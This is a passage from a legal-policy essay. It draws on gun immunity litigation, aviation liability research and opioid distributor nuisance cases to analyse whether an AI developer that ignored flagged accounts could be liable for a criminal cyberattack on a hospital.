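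The actual estimate was close to that. Tabarrok's summary in Marginal Revolution, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), reports that the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6% when the makers' liability ended. It fell because owners who could no longer sue took more care, mainly by modestly changing how much and what kind of flying they did. The makers had built these planes decades earlier and could not redesign them, so the study measures almost only the behavior of owners and pilots.

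The study therefore answers a different question well, but it cannot show whether immunity leads a manufacturer to spend less on the safety of its next product, as critics of the PLCAA allege. Its result also depends on victims being able to protect themselves, as a pilot can by staying on the ground in bad weather. A stranger whom a robber shoots has no similar choice. The Federal Aviation Administration also still had to certify new aircraft designs after 1994, whereas no federal agency checks whether a pistol has a sensible safety.

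Liability can also make a product more dangerous by making the safer new version too expensive. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews 2008) found that small-plane makers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and attributes a 90% fall in sales of new small planes to that increase. Owners kept flying old planes, and the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35% from 1981 to 2000. The early 1980s also brought a deep recession, so liability may not explain the whole fall in sales. Similarly, a gun maker that had to pay for every shooting might charge so much for a new pistol with better safeguards that people bought used ones without them.

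### Customers, regulators and immunity

Customers' hostility is the best-supported explanation for the lack of smart guns. It hurt Smith & Wesson five years before the PLCAA and stopped Armatix nine years after it. But customers were partly objecting to gun control rather than to safety features. Smith & Wesson had supplied trigger locks since 1997 without a boycott, and its customers left when it signed a deal with the Clinton administration that regulated dealers.

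The boycott also depended on customers being able to switch to competitors such as Sturm Ruger, which overtook Smith & Wesson as the largest handgun maker that summer. If the threat of liability had pushed the big manufacturers to make similar changes together, no single one would have lost so much business. Immunity matters most here, because it let each company refuse to make the changes without worrying that it would later be held liable. Immunity and customers' hostility therefore probably reinforced each other, and estimating either one alone would miss part of its effect.

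The lack of regulation predates the city suits, so it can't explain why Smith & Wesson changed course in 2000 or Glock in 2025. But it helps explain why so much depended on the courts. An aircraft maker with immunity from lawsuits still faces other checks, but immunity can remove nearly the only check on the maker of a gun that works as designed.

AI developers are closer to the gun makers on this point, because Congress has given no agency the power to certify models the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies planes. They also face the same competitive problem as Smith & Wesson. A developer that was alone in requiring proof of identity for advanced security work would lose some honest customers to its rivals. It would have more reason to adopt the check if those rivals could also expect to pay damages for attacks.

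The aircraft study is more relevant to the hospital than to most victims of gun crime. A hospital that knew it could not sue the developer might spend more on backup systems, as the plane owners changed how they flew, but its patients could not take similar precautions. The developer, the only company that had received a warning about the two accounts, would also have less reason to read it.

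## Soto v. Bushmaster and Mexico's suit: two attempts to get past the gun immunity law

The PLCAA's defect exception does not help victims of a deliberate shooting, so their lawyers have turned to the predicate exception, which allows suits against companies that knowingly broke a law "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns. Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used it to sue over a rifle's advertising and settled for $73 million. Mexico used it to sue over gun smuggling and lost unanimously in the U.S. Supreme Court.

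### The Sandy Hook families and the rifle's advertising

On December 14, 2012, Adam Lanza, who was 20, shot his way into Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut, and killed 20 first graders and six staff members in less than five minutes. He used a Bushmaster XM15-E2S, a semiautomatic rifle closely related to the army's M16. His mother had bought it legally from a Connecticut gun shop in March 2010. The estates of nine victims sued Remington, the company behind the Bushmaster brand, along with a distributor and the shop. In *Soto v. Bushmaster Firearms International, LLC* (2019), the Connecticut Supreme Court decided which of their claims could continue.

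The families first tried negligent entrustment, which the PLCAA also allows. That claim ordinarily depends on what the supplier knew about the person receiving the gun, and nobody had reason to suspect Lanza's mother. The families argued that the claim should also cover any dangerous user the companies could foresee. They alleged that Remington aimed its marketing at young men who play shooting games, and that buyers often share rifles with their sons. The court accepted that a supplier can be careless in handing something to a class of unfit people, such as a car to young children. But the families claimed only that a very few young men commit mass shootings, not that young men as a class cannot handle a rifle safely. On that theory, every sale of such a rifle to a civilian would be negligent, which is close to the claim that California's high court had rejected in *Merrill*.

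Their other claim relied on the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act, which bans unfair and deceptive conduct in any business. The families argued that selling the rifle to civilians at all was unfair, but they sued more than four years after the sale, past the act's three-year limit. Their objection to Remington's advertising of the rifle survived because the complaint described the advertising in the present tense, as still going on.

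According to the complaint, Remington's catalogs showed soldiers on patrol in a jungle and called civilian rifles "the ultimate combat weapons system." One advertisement showed the rifle in close-up with the words "Forces of opposition, bow down. You are single-handedly outnumbered." The families argued that this marketing promoted the rifle for illegal attacks on people rather than for hunting or self-defense. The trial judge dismissed the claim because the families had never done business with the companies. The high court reinstated it because the legislature had long ago removed a requirement that the plaintiff be a customer.

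The court then had to decide whether a law about business in general is "applicable" to the marketing of guns. Four of the seven justices thought it was, reading the word in its dictionary sense of "capable of being applied." They pointed out that in 2005 no federal statute and very few state ones dealt specifically with gun advertising, so a narrower reading would give the word "marketing" in the exception almost no purpose. In the same year Congress considered a similar immunity for fast-food companies, with a similar exception, and the committee report on that bill said state deceptive-practices laws would fall within the exception.

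The best argument against this reading is that nearly any gun suit could then invoke some general statute, leaving the immunity with little effect. The majority responded with a narrow ruling. It assumed, without deciding, that a general nuisance statute might not qualify, and it allowed only the claim that one company had promoted one line of rifles for criminal attacks. Chief Justice Richard Robinson and two colleagues dissented from that part of the decision. The industry's trade association, NSSF (2019), said Robinson had rightly rejected an overly broad interpretation.

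### How the $73 million settlement came about

In November 2019 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Remington's appeal, so the advertising claim went back to the trial court. Remington filed for bankruptcy in July 2020, for the second time in just over two years, and sold its businesses, leaving its insurance as the main source of money for the families. The company offered about $33 million in July 2021. In February 2022 four insurers agreed to pay $73 million, or about $8 million per family if the nine shared it equally. The families also won the right to publish internal company documents.

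No court decided whether the advertising broke Connecticut law or caused the shooting. Causation would have been difficult to prove, because Lanza's mother had chosen and bought the rifle. The families alleged that Lanza had dreamed of joining the Army Rangers, that the military advertising therefore appealed to him, and that he picked the Bushmaster over three handguns, a shotgun and two other rifles. They claimed that he would have killed fewer people with a different gun, so they did not have to show that he would not have attacked without the advertising.

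The settlement is weak evidence of how a jury would have decided. The company was bankrupt, so its insurers had no future sales to protect, and they faced a trial in which jurors would hear how 20 small children died.

### State laws written to fit the exception

*Soto* did not bind courts outside Connecticut. In 2009, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, had read the exception more narrowly. It held that the exception does not cover statutes that merely codify general tort law, as the Federalist Society's *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* explains. A legislature can avoid this dispute by passing a law that is expressly about guns.

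New York did so in 2021. Under its statute, quoted in New York's *Brief in Opposition* (2026), gun companies must not knowingly or recklessly endanger public safety by selling or marketing guns in unlawful or unreasonable ways. They must also use "reasonable controls and procedures" to keep their products from unlawful possession, use and sale. These controls include screening buyers, preventing theft and refusing sales to straw purchasers. The state, local governments and injured people can all sue.

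NSSF and 14 of its members challenged the law before New York had enforced it against any of them. In July 2025 the Second Circuit ruled for the state in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James*, with Judge Lee writing the opinion. Because the challengers attacked the whole statute, they had to show that it had no valid application, which is a very hard test to meet. Judge Dennis Jacobs agreed with the result but called the law "a broad public nuisance statute," according to JURIST's *US federal appeals court upholds New York law allowing lawsuits* (2025). He left room for companies to argue that the PLCAA bars particular suits under it.

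On June 15, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal, according to *US Supreme Court rebuffs challenge to New York law allowing lawsuits* (Stempel, 2026). The refusal sets no precedent. An NSSF spokesman told the Miami Herald that holding gun companies responsible for crimes was like charging Ford and Anheuser-Busch for drunk driving. But liability under New York's law depends on whether a company used reasonable controls, so the comparison would be fair only if companies had to pay whenever somebody misused their guns. A hostile jury might overlook that distinction.

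The state has used the law mainly where the alleged misconduct is plain. It sued distributors of parts for "ghost guns," which buyers assemble at home and which have no serial number. The state alleges that one distributor, Indie Guns, advertised its products as "UNSERIALIZED UNREGISTERED UNTRACEABLE" and presented itself as helping customers evade gun laws, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *The Supreme Court's Cert Denial in NSSF v. James Paves the Way*, a law firm article that favors such statutes.

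About ten states have similar laws, according to Armstrong & Getty's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge To New York Firearms Liability Law* (2026). Illinois is one of them, and Chicago relies on the Illinois law in its suit over Glock switches. The city told the judge about the New York decision in its *Motion for Leave to File Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025).

New Jersey's law is in more doubt. In 2023 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit dismissed NSSF's challenge to it as premature, but in September 2026 the court let a new challenge proceed, according to Turley (2026), in *Lock and [Re-]Loaded*. Turley, a law professor, thinks the PLCAA overrides the law. If the Third Circuit agrees, its ruling will conflict with the Second Circuit's, and the Supreme Court would have a much stronger reason to take up the question.

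### Mexico's suit and the meaning of aiding and abetting

Mexico sued seven American gun makers and a distributor in 2021. The country has one gun store, and its government says up to 90% of the guns that police recover at crime scenes there came from the United States. Most of Mexico's claims were for negligence, which the PLCAA bars. To use the predicate exception, Mexico argued that the makers had aided and abetted dealers who broke federal law by selling to smugglers. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2022, and an appeals court revived part of it in January 2024.

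In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), a unanimous Supreme Court reversed the appeals court. Justice Kagan wrote that to aid and abet a crime, a person must do something to further it and must intend it to succeed. A failure to act seldom counts unless the person had a separate duty to act. A merchant who sells to the public does not become an accomplice just by knowing that some customers will misuse the goods. Mexico also made its case harder to prove by accusing the whole industry of helping unnamed dealers in countless sales, because a charge that broad requires proof of help that is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable."

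Kagan compared two earlier cases. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), a mail-order drug company had supplied morphine to John Tate, a small-town doctor who was distributing it illegally. An ordinary doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, while Tate was buying 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. The company gave him special discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, although the federal Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. The Court upheld the company's conviction because it had worked to increase Tate's illegal trade.

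In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding ISIS, the terrorist group behind the attack. The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS supporters used their sites to recruit and raise money, and did too little to remove them. The Supreme Court ordered the suit dismissed. It found that the companies had treated ISIS like their billion other users and had at most "stood back and watched."

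Mexico's allegations fell into three groups, and Kagan thought all of them closer to *Twitter*:

- **Supplying dealers known to be crooked.** Mexico said the makers knew which dealers sold to smugglers and kept supplying them. But the makers sell to independent distributors, who sell to the dealers, and Mexico neither named the dealers nor showed that the makers tracked them. Its complaint cited a newspaper's list of the 12 dealers whose guns turned up most often in Mexico, but those shops might simply have sold more guns or stood nearer the border. Kagan also doubted that supplying a known lawbreaker on the same terms as everybody else could ever be enough.
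- **Failing to impose controls.** Mexico wanted the makers to ban bulk sales and sales at gun shows and to monitor dealers, much as Smith & Wesson had promised to do in 2000. Kagan agreed that a responsible company might well do these things. Not doing them was still a failure to act.
- **Design and marketing.** Mexico pointed to military-style rifles, to guns with serial numbers that criminals could remove, and to a Colt pistol bearing the image of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata. Kagan replied that many law-abiding people buy the rifles, and that millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans might like the pistol.

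The ruling on marketing does not overturn *Soto*. The Sandy Hook families accused Remington itself of breaking a state advertising law, so they did not need to show that it had helped anyone else break the law. They also alleged that its advertisements promoted attacks on people, whereas a picture of Zapata does not suggest any crime.

### Is continuing to sell a failure to act?

The Harvard Law Review's commentary on the case argues that the Court's distinction between acting and failing to act depends too much on wording. A driver who hits a pedestrian has "failed to brake," but nobody would call that a mere omission. Likewise, one can describe a company that keeps shipping guns to a corrupt dealer as failing to stop or as selling him more guns. A business with a long record of routine sales can present its next sale as merely continuing them.

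The commentary adds that this distinction appears nowhere in the PLCAA. It also finds evidence that Congress wanted to preserve such suits. In 2002 two snipers killed ten people in and around Washington, D.C., with a Bushmaster rifle from a shop called Bull's Eye. Federal audits had repeatedly found that guns were disappearing from the shop, and Bushmaster allegedly kept supplying it. The two companies settled with the victims' families for a total of $2.5 million. Supporters of the PLCAA assured Congress that its exceptions would allow a suit like that one, at least against the dealer.

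The criticism is convincing about continued supply, because sending more guns to a dealer known to break the law is plainly an act. It is less convincing about the missing controls, which were omissions. The commentary also concedes that the sniper case involved one named dealer. Since Mexico named no dealer, the Court did not need to decide the case of a maker that knows exactly which dealer is breaking the law.

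Defenders of the ruling think this gap in Mexico's case was decisive. The Federalist Society's commentary says Mexico was really complaining about American gun policy, because it described only lawful business by companies that knew a few unnamed shops would break the law. In a separate opinion, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson made the related point that Congress had preserved liability only for breaking duties that "the People, rather than the courts, had chosen to impose." Jackson's argument counts against Mexico but supports New York, whose legislature did impose a duty.

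In another separate opinion, Justice Clarence Thomas suggested that the predicate exception may require an earlier finding, by a court or some other tribunal, that the company broke the law. If the Court adopts that view, courts will dismiss most predicate suits at the outset. The Sandy Hook families could not have met the requirement, because no tribunal had found that Remington broke any law.

Mexico has a better chance in Arizona, where it sued five gun dealers in 2022. The dealers sell directly to buyers, without a distributor in between. A judge let that case go ahead, and the two sides were exchanging evidence when the Supreme Court ruled, according to Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity*.

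### Did the developer help the hospital's attackers?

The hospital could accuse the developer of aiding and abetting the criminal group, but it would probably lose on the facts so far.

| Case | What the company knew | How it treated the lawbreaker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Direct Sales* | Tate was ordering vastly more morphine than a normal practice could use | It gave him discounts and pressed him to buy more | Guilty |
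| *Twitter* | Some users supported ISIS | Like any other user | Not liable |
| Mexico's suit | Some unidentified dealers sold to smugglers | Like any other dealer | Not liable |
| The hospital example | Its monitoring had flagged two accounts | Like any other customer | Probably not liable |

The hospital's case is stronger than Mexico's because the hospital can name the accounts and the attack, and because the developer dealt with the group directly. The hospital could also argue that a model that writes malicious code on request does more than a website that carries other people's posts. The developer would reply that its model answers everyone automatically. In *Twitter*, the plaintiffs pointed to software that recommended ISIS videos to likely viewers, but the Court treated it as passive because it worked the same way for all content.

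Intent is the bigger obstacle. An unread flag suggests that the developer was careless, not that it wanted the attack to succeed. The answer could change if a salesperson had read the flag, seen what the group was doing, and offered it a discount and a higher usage limit. That would look much like *Direct Sales*.

None of this decides an ordinary negligence claim, which doesn't require intent. Mexico lost its negligence claims because the PLCAA barred them, and the Supreme Court did not find that the gun makers had been careful. No such law protects AI developers, so the hospital can sue for negligence without having to show that the developer broke a statute.

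The developer would still quote Kagan's sentence about merchants, and it might persuade a judge, since courts are also reluctant to penalize inaction when deciding whether a duty exists. But her sentence defines an accomplice under federal law, and each state sets its own duty of care. A state could also remove the difficulty by passing a law that requires AI developers to use reasonable controls against criminal use, as New York requires of gun companies. The developer's failure to act on the flag could then itself be evidence of a violation.

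### Advertising to criminals and overstating safety

*Soto* suggests a different claim, based on the developer's advertising. A developer that advertised its model on a hacking forum as one that never asks what the code is for would be inviting illegal use, much as Indie Guns allegedly did. A developer that only advertised its model as the best at finding security flaws would have a good defense, because security firms want that ability for lawful work, just as the Zapata pistol may have appealed to law-abiding buyers.

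A developer might instead falsely promise that its model would refuse to help hackers. Several states accuse OpenAI of overstating its safety in this way. Such a promise may deceive customers and parents, but a criminal group would hardly choose a model because of it. The hospital would struggle to connect the promise to the attack unless the hospital itself had relied on it, for example by spending less on its defenses. A claim that the developer courted criminals is easier to link to the harm, because the group may have signed up in response.

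The hospital might be able to prove that link, whereas the Sandy Hook families had to infer from Lanza's ambitions that advertising had influenced him. A developer's records may show that a user signed up through a particular advertisement and what that user asked for first. The hospital would still have to show that the group would have done less damage with another company's model. It would also need a state whose trade-practices law, like Connecticut's, allows suits by people who had no business relationship with the company.

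This claim also works for a downloadable model, where most of the others fail. If a developer published a version with the refusals removed and advertised it to people who wanted to break into networks, the wrongful act would be the advertising, so it would not matter that the developer could no longer control the copies. Causation would be harder to prove, though, because the developer might have no record of who downloaded the model or why.

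## Opioid pharmacies and distributors: liability for ignoring warning signs

A federal regulation dating from 1971 required opioid distributors to look for suspicious orders and report them, whereas gun makers could argue in court that no law required them to study where their guns went. Local governments based nuisance suits on the distributors' duty and on a similar one that applies to pharmacists. Juries in Ohio and Baltimore found the companies responsible, while a judge in West Virginia twice ruled in the companies' favor. By December 2026, none of these plaintiffs still had an award.

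### The duty to check orders and prescriptions

The Controlled Substances Act creates a closed chain of supply. Everyone who makes, ships, prescribes or dispenses opioids must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and manufacturers and distributors may sell only to other registered parties. The DEA can refuse or revoke a registration. It cannot inspect every order, so it depends on the companies to watch for diversion, the movement of legally made drugs into illegal use.

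The regulation, 21 CFR 1301.74(b), requires a distributor to "design and operate a system" to find suspicious orders and to report them to the DEA. The text, which FindLaw reproduces, covers orders of unusual size or frequency and orders well outside the normal pattern. It does not specify whether the distributor may ship them. The DEA told companies in 2007 that they could not, according to *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation* (2025), a ruling by the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers West Virginia. In 2017 another federal appeals court explained that, after reporting a suspicious order, a distributor must either refuse to ship it or investigate and conclude that the drugs are unlikely to reach the illegal market. Congress added the reporting duty to the Act in 2018.

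DEA's *Suspicious Orders (SORS) Q&A* explains that federal law neither limits how many pills a pharmacy can order nor requires companies to set limits. AmerisourceBergen, a distributor now called Cencora, set each pharmacy's limit at three times its average monthly order over the previous four months. A pharmacy that normally bought 10,000 pills a month would have a limit of 30,000. If it then ordered 29,000 a month for four months, its limit would rise to 87,000, and after four months at 86,000 it would rise to 258,000. The pharmacy's orders would have grown more than eightfold without reaching its limit, so a formula like this catches a sudden jump but misses steady growth.

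According to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *DEA's manufacturer and distributor data-collection requirements are changing*, pharmacists have a "corresponding responsibility" to make sure that a prescription has a legitimate medical purpose, even when a doctor has signed it. A pharmacist should hesitate if, for example, a patient has driven two hours to the pharmacy, pays cash and presents the same prescription as six other customers that morning.

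### How a broken rule became a public nuisance

The Controlled Substances Act does not let a county sue a distributor for breaking it. Local governments therefore turned to public nuisance, a state-law claim in which a federal violation can count. Under the second Restatement of Torts, which many state courts follow, an interference with a public right may be unreasonable because a statute or regulation forbids the conduct. A county could argue that the distributor broke federal law by shipping orders it should have stopped, that the pills fed addiction across the county, and that the distributor should pay to repair the damage.

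This approach avoided two problems that had defeated the gun plaintiffs. New York's highest court found that gun makers owed strangers no duty, and the Illinois judges faulted Chicago for not naming a rule the companies had broken. The opioid plaintiffs could cite a duty already in the federal rules and company records showing how staff had carried it out. They still had to persuade judges that nuisance law covers the sale of a lawful product, a claim Oklahoma's highest court had rejected.

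### Lake and Trumbull counties

Two Ohio counties sued CVS, Walgreens and Walmart, alleging that the pharmacy chains had filled opioid prescriptions "without controls in place" to stop illicit ones, as a federal appeals court put it (quoted in Dechert, 2024). A federal jury found the chains responsible in 2021. The next year Judge Dan Polster, who was also managing the national opioid litigation, ordered them to pay about $650 million (Loveland Magazine, *Ohio Supreme Court*).

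The chains appealed, arguing that an Ohio statute had abolished this kind of claim. The appeals court referred the question to the Supreme Court of Ohio, which agreed with the chains in *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* (2024). It held that the Ohio Product Liability Act abolishes every common-law nuisance claim arising from the sale of a product, even when the plaintiffs, like the counties here, seek abatement rather than ordinary damages. According to Court News Ohio's summary, the counties could sue only by following the Act's procedures.

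The $650 million order could not stand after that answer, although no court had found that the pharmacies had acted carefully. The verdict is still some evidence of how jurors see a company that relies on a doctor's signature. It is better evidence about pharmacists than distributors, because a pharmacist sees the patient and the prescription.

### Huntington and Cabell County

The defendants in West Virginia were AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson, which together ship about 90% of the country's opioids. They sent 81 million painkillers to Cabell County over eight years, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge rules for drug distributors in opioid trial*. That is about 540 for each of the nearly 150,000 people the appeals court counted in the county and its largest city, Huntington. The rate of fatal overdoses there rose from 16.6 per 100,000 people in 2001 to 213.9 in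 2017. Communities in the state had stayed out of the distributors' national settlement in the hope of recovering more, Insurance Journal reported.

Judge David Faber heard 70 witnesses in a 2021 trial without a jury and ruled for the distributors in July 2022. He held that West Virginia's nuisance law protects public property and resources and does not cover the sale of medicine. He also found that the companies had done what the Act required, which he interpreted as a duty to avoid supplying pharmacies that were in effect part of the illegal market. In his view, doctors who overprescribed, pharmacists who filled the prescriptions and people who diverted the pills had all broken the chain of causation.

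The Fourth Circuit set that judgment aside in October 2025. It had asked West Virginia's highest court whether opioid distribution could be a public nuisance. When that court declined to answer, the federal judges predicted that it would say yes. They also held that the Act requires a distributor to examine each order, even if the pharmacy is respectable. They reasoned that much of the damage has already happened by the time a pharmacy becomes an outlet for the illegal market.

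This reading made the companies' own records much more important. From 2007 to 2011, AmerisourceBergen logged 775 orders from one Cabell County pharmacy that exceeded the limit it had set, and it reported 16 of them to the DEA. An employee's email warned pharmacies that they were near their limits and could ask for higher ones, to avoid "a bunch of orders" being reported to the agency as suspicious. McKesson employees called their company's limit increases "almost automatic." In one case, McKesson seems to have raised a pharmacy's limit by about 30% because the pharmacy was marketing its opioid business aggressively to doctors.

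The judges also thought Faber had too quickly treated the doctors as a separate cause. The top 1% of prescribers in the county accounted for more than 40% of the pills in some years. Two of them, Deleno Webb and Philip Fisher, together prescribed more than 24 million pills, and both eventually lost their licenses. The distributors had access to data that would have identified such doctors, and one pharmacy had emailed AmerisourceBergen a list that included both names. Under West Virginia law, a later act does not excuse a defendant who could reasonably have foreseen it, and a defendant who blames a later act must prove that it was the only proximate cause.

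Finally, the judges held that abatement can include money to repair the harm, so the plaintiffs' $2.5 billion, 15-year plan was not invalid from the start. The lawyer Eric Alexander criticized the ruling for extending state law without guidance from the state's high court, according to Holland & Knight's *Fourth Circuit Revives Problematic Public Nuisance Claim* (2025). The criticism has some force, because West Virginia's high court had been asked the question and declined to answer it.

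The case went back to Faber, who ruled for the distributors again in November 2026. In a 243-page decision, he attributed the volume of pills to a change in medical practice, as doctors, most of them acting in good faith, prescribed more opioids for pain. Jenkins (2026), in *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors*, quotes his point that distributors received bulk orders and "did not see individual prescriptions." According to Faber, the plaintiffs' theory was that the volume was unreasonable in itself. He found no competent evidence that illegal prescribing had brought the drugs in.

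That is a good answer to the claim that too many pills arrived, since a distributor cannot easily second-guess thousands of honest doctors, but it is weaker on the 775 orders, because the company had set that pharmacy's limit itself and could have investigated each order without seeing any prescriptions. The plaintiffs' lawyer has said they will appeal, and the appeal may well depend on how Faber dealt with those orders.

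### Baltimore

Baltimore sued McKesson and Cencora, two of the same three companies, and tried its case before a jury. According to the Miami Herald, the city said the two had shipped 320 million oxycodone pills there from 2006 to 2019. It accused them of ignoring signs of diversion, which they denied. In November 2024 the jury awarded $266 million for the city's past costs.

Judge Lawrence Fletcher-Hill upheld the finding of liability, but in June 2025 he called the award "grossly excessive" and offered the city a choice between just under $52 million and a new trial on damages. The city's lawyers had not proved their claim that the two distributors caused 97% of the opioid damage, according to Filter's *Judge Offers Baltimore $100 million for OD Crisis*. That August he added about $100 million for abatement, although the city had asked for $5.2 billion. The city accepted the total of $152.3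 million.

Baltimore lost its public nuisance verdict after Maryland's highest court decided *Express Scripts v. Anne Arundel County* in March 2026, a suit against pharmacies and the firms that manage prescription benefits. The court held that licensed companies do not create a public nuisance by dispensing controlled drugs or by running the benefit plans that cover them, according to Law360's *Maryland Supreme Court Holds Opioid Claims Do Not Constitute Public Nuisance* (2026). It said it had never let a government recover damages for a public nuisance, Insurance Journal's *Maryland Top Court Nixes Baltimore's $152 Million Opioid Public Nuisance Verdict* (2026) reported. Some justices thought the majority had gone too far, according to Conduit Street's *Deep Dive* (2026).

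On April 24, 2026, the court vacated Baltimore's judgment in a brief order and returned the case to the trial court, without explaining how a ruling about dispensing drugs and managing benefits applied to wholesale distributors. One lawyer told the Miami Herald that the case was over, and that *Express Scripts* had also held that federal law preempted such claims.

### What decided the three cases

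| Case | Result at trial | What happened next | Main reason the plaintiffs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake and Trumbull counties | Jury verdict in 2021, then an order for about $650 million | Ohio's highest court rejected the claim in 2024 | A statute had replaced the common law |
| Huntington and Cabell County | Ruling for the distributors in 2022 | Appeals court set it aside in 2025; same judge, same result in November 2026 | The judge blamed good-faith prescribing |
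| Baltimore | Jury award of $266 million, cut to $152.3 million | Maryland's highest court vacated it in April 2026 | Maryland nuisance law did not cover the claim |

The volume of pills did not decide these cases. Baltimore had about 569,000 residents in 2022, so its figure comes to some 560 pills a person over 14 years, or 40 a year. Cabell County's comes to nearly 70 a year, yet the county lost at trial and the city won. (The comparison is rough, because Baltimore's figure covers oxycodone only.)

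The companies' own data made more difference, though this depended partly on who weighed it. Judge Faber accepted that doctors' signatures excused the companies, but two juries did not. However, judges decide whether the law allows a claim, and the highest courts in Ohio and Maryland removed the legal basis for the claims after the verdicts. In San Francisco, by contrast, a federal judge found Walgreens liable in 2022 for contributing substantially to the city's opioid epidemic. Most governments settled without a trial, so few courts have ruled on the evidence.

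### Flagged orders and flagged accounts

The developer in the hospital example is much like a distributor whose software has held an order, because the developer's own system flagged two customers and someone had to decide what to do about them.

| | Opioid distributor | Developer of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty to monitor | Statute, regulation and DEA registration | Usually the company's own policy |
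| Who sets the threshold for a flag | The company | The company |
| What the company can see | Bulk orders from a known pharmacy | The user's requests and the model's answers, unless a contract limits review |
| What it must do after a flag | Report the order, and either refuse it or investigate | No general rule says |

If the distributors' rule applied to AI, the hospital would have a simple case on breach. The developer would have had to suspend or investigate the two accounts, and for five weeks it did neither. Without such a rule, the hospital has to ask a court to create the duty, which *Hamilton* makes difficult.

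Faber's reasons for excusing the distributors would help the developer less. Distributors could assume that a licensed doctor had judged each patient's needs, but no professional vouches for most people who open an AI account. The developer can also learn more from reading requests than a distributor can from a bulk order. Faber's reasoning fits better where a developer sells a reputable security firm access to its model and one of the firm's employees turns out to be a criminal, because the developer might fairly rely on the firm to check its own staff.

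The developer has a causation argument that the distributors lacked. The criminal group meant to do harm, while most of the doctors acted in good faith, and courts are more willing to treat a deliberate crime as a superseding cause. West Virginia's rule would weaken that argument, because a flag for malicious code is good evidence that the developer could foresee the attack.

The developer's internal messages could matter more than its flags. Suppose its staff raised the alert threshold the month before the attack. If they did so because 98% of alerts were false, they may have improved the system by letting reviewers concentrate on the serious ones. But if an email showed that they did it so that fewer accounts would need review, the hospital would have evidence like AmerisourceBergen's warning to its pharmacies.

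The hospital might have trouble bringing a nuisance claim itself. In 2025 Maine's highest court rejected a nuisance claim by nonprofit hospitals against opioid companies because the hospitals' injuries were not different enough from the public's. A hospital that criminals singled out would at least have a more distinctive injury.

In Ohio, a government would also have to be careful how it described the model. If the court treated the model as a product, as plaintiffs with design-defect claims want, the statute that ended the pharmacy case would probably bar a nuisance claim too. If the court treated it as a service, the nuisance claim might survive, but a design-defect claim would be harder to win. Maryland's ruling is narrower in one way, because it concerned licensed dispensing and AI developers have no license. But the court's refusal to award damages for nuisance would still apply to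 them.

### What the law requires of developers

California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, but neither imposes a duty comparable to the suspicious-order rule. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. The act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It does not require developers to monitor accounts for ordinary crime.

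New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The attorney general enforces the law in each state, and neither law gives victims of an attack a right to sue.

A victim might still use a violation in a negligence suit, because many states treat breaking a safety law as negligence, or as strong evidence of it, even if the law grants no right to sue. The plaintiff must show that the law was meant to prevent that kind of harm and to protect people in the plaintiff's position. The hospital would struggle to show either. Its $40 million loss is far below California's threshold, and SB 53's cyberattack category covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but a criminal group directed this one.

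The developer's published framework might help the hospital more than the statute would. If the developer had promised to review serious cyber alerts within two days, it would struggle to argue that five weeks was reasonable. But developers write their own frameworks, much as distributors set their own limits, so a developer can reduce this risk by promising less.

No federal statute requires AI developers to look for misuse in general. The nearest equivalent is the law on child sexual abuse material, which requires online service providers to report material they learn of to a national clearinghouse but expressly does not require them to search for it. The opioid rule is stricter because it requires companies both to have a system for finding suspicious orders and to report the orders it finds.

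### Does liability reward not looking?

A developer could object that liability for ignored flags penalizes the companies that monitor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers each have 200 accounts belonging to criminals every month, and that each account left open leads to $100,000 of harm. The first developer monitors its accounts, closes 180 of the 200 and ignores its flags on the other 20. The second doesn't monitor, so all 200 stay open.

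| | Harm to victims | Liability for ignored flags only | Liability if the law also requires reasonable monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors but ignores 20 flags | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Does not monitor | $20 million | Nothing | Up to $20 million |

Under the narrower rule, the developer that allowed ten times the harm pays nothing. The opioid evidence suggests the worry is realistic, since AmerisourceBergen's email encouraged pharmacies to ask for higher limits so that fewer orders would reach the DEA. But companies also have reasons to monitor that are unrelated to lawsuits, such as protecting their own systems and keeping business customers, so a developer would probably not stop monitoring altogether. It might instead keep fewer records or set its alerts to catch less.

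Requiring a reasonable monitoring system, as the DEA's opioid rule does, removes most of the incentive to avoid looking, because failing to look is then a breach. Some incentive remained under that rule because distributors set their own thresholds, and raising one did not in itself break any regulation. A rule for AI developers would work better if it also required them to record why they changed a threshold. Without a statute, courts could still reduce the incentive by asking what a reasonable developer would have known, so that a company could not escape liability by avoiding the information.

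A duty to monitor customers would not cover a downloadable model, because the developer has no accounts to monitor. A strict duty could make publishing the weights more attractive by letting developers avoid both the cost of monitoring and the liability. To prevent that, lawmakers would have to regulate the decision to publish. The opioid rules have no equivalent, because distributors could not lawfully give pills to everyone who asked.

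## What changed opioid companies' conduct: partial legal shields and large settlements

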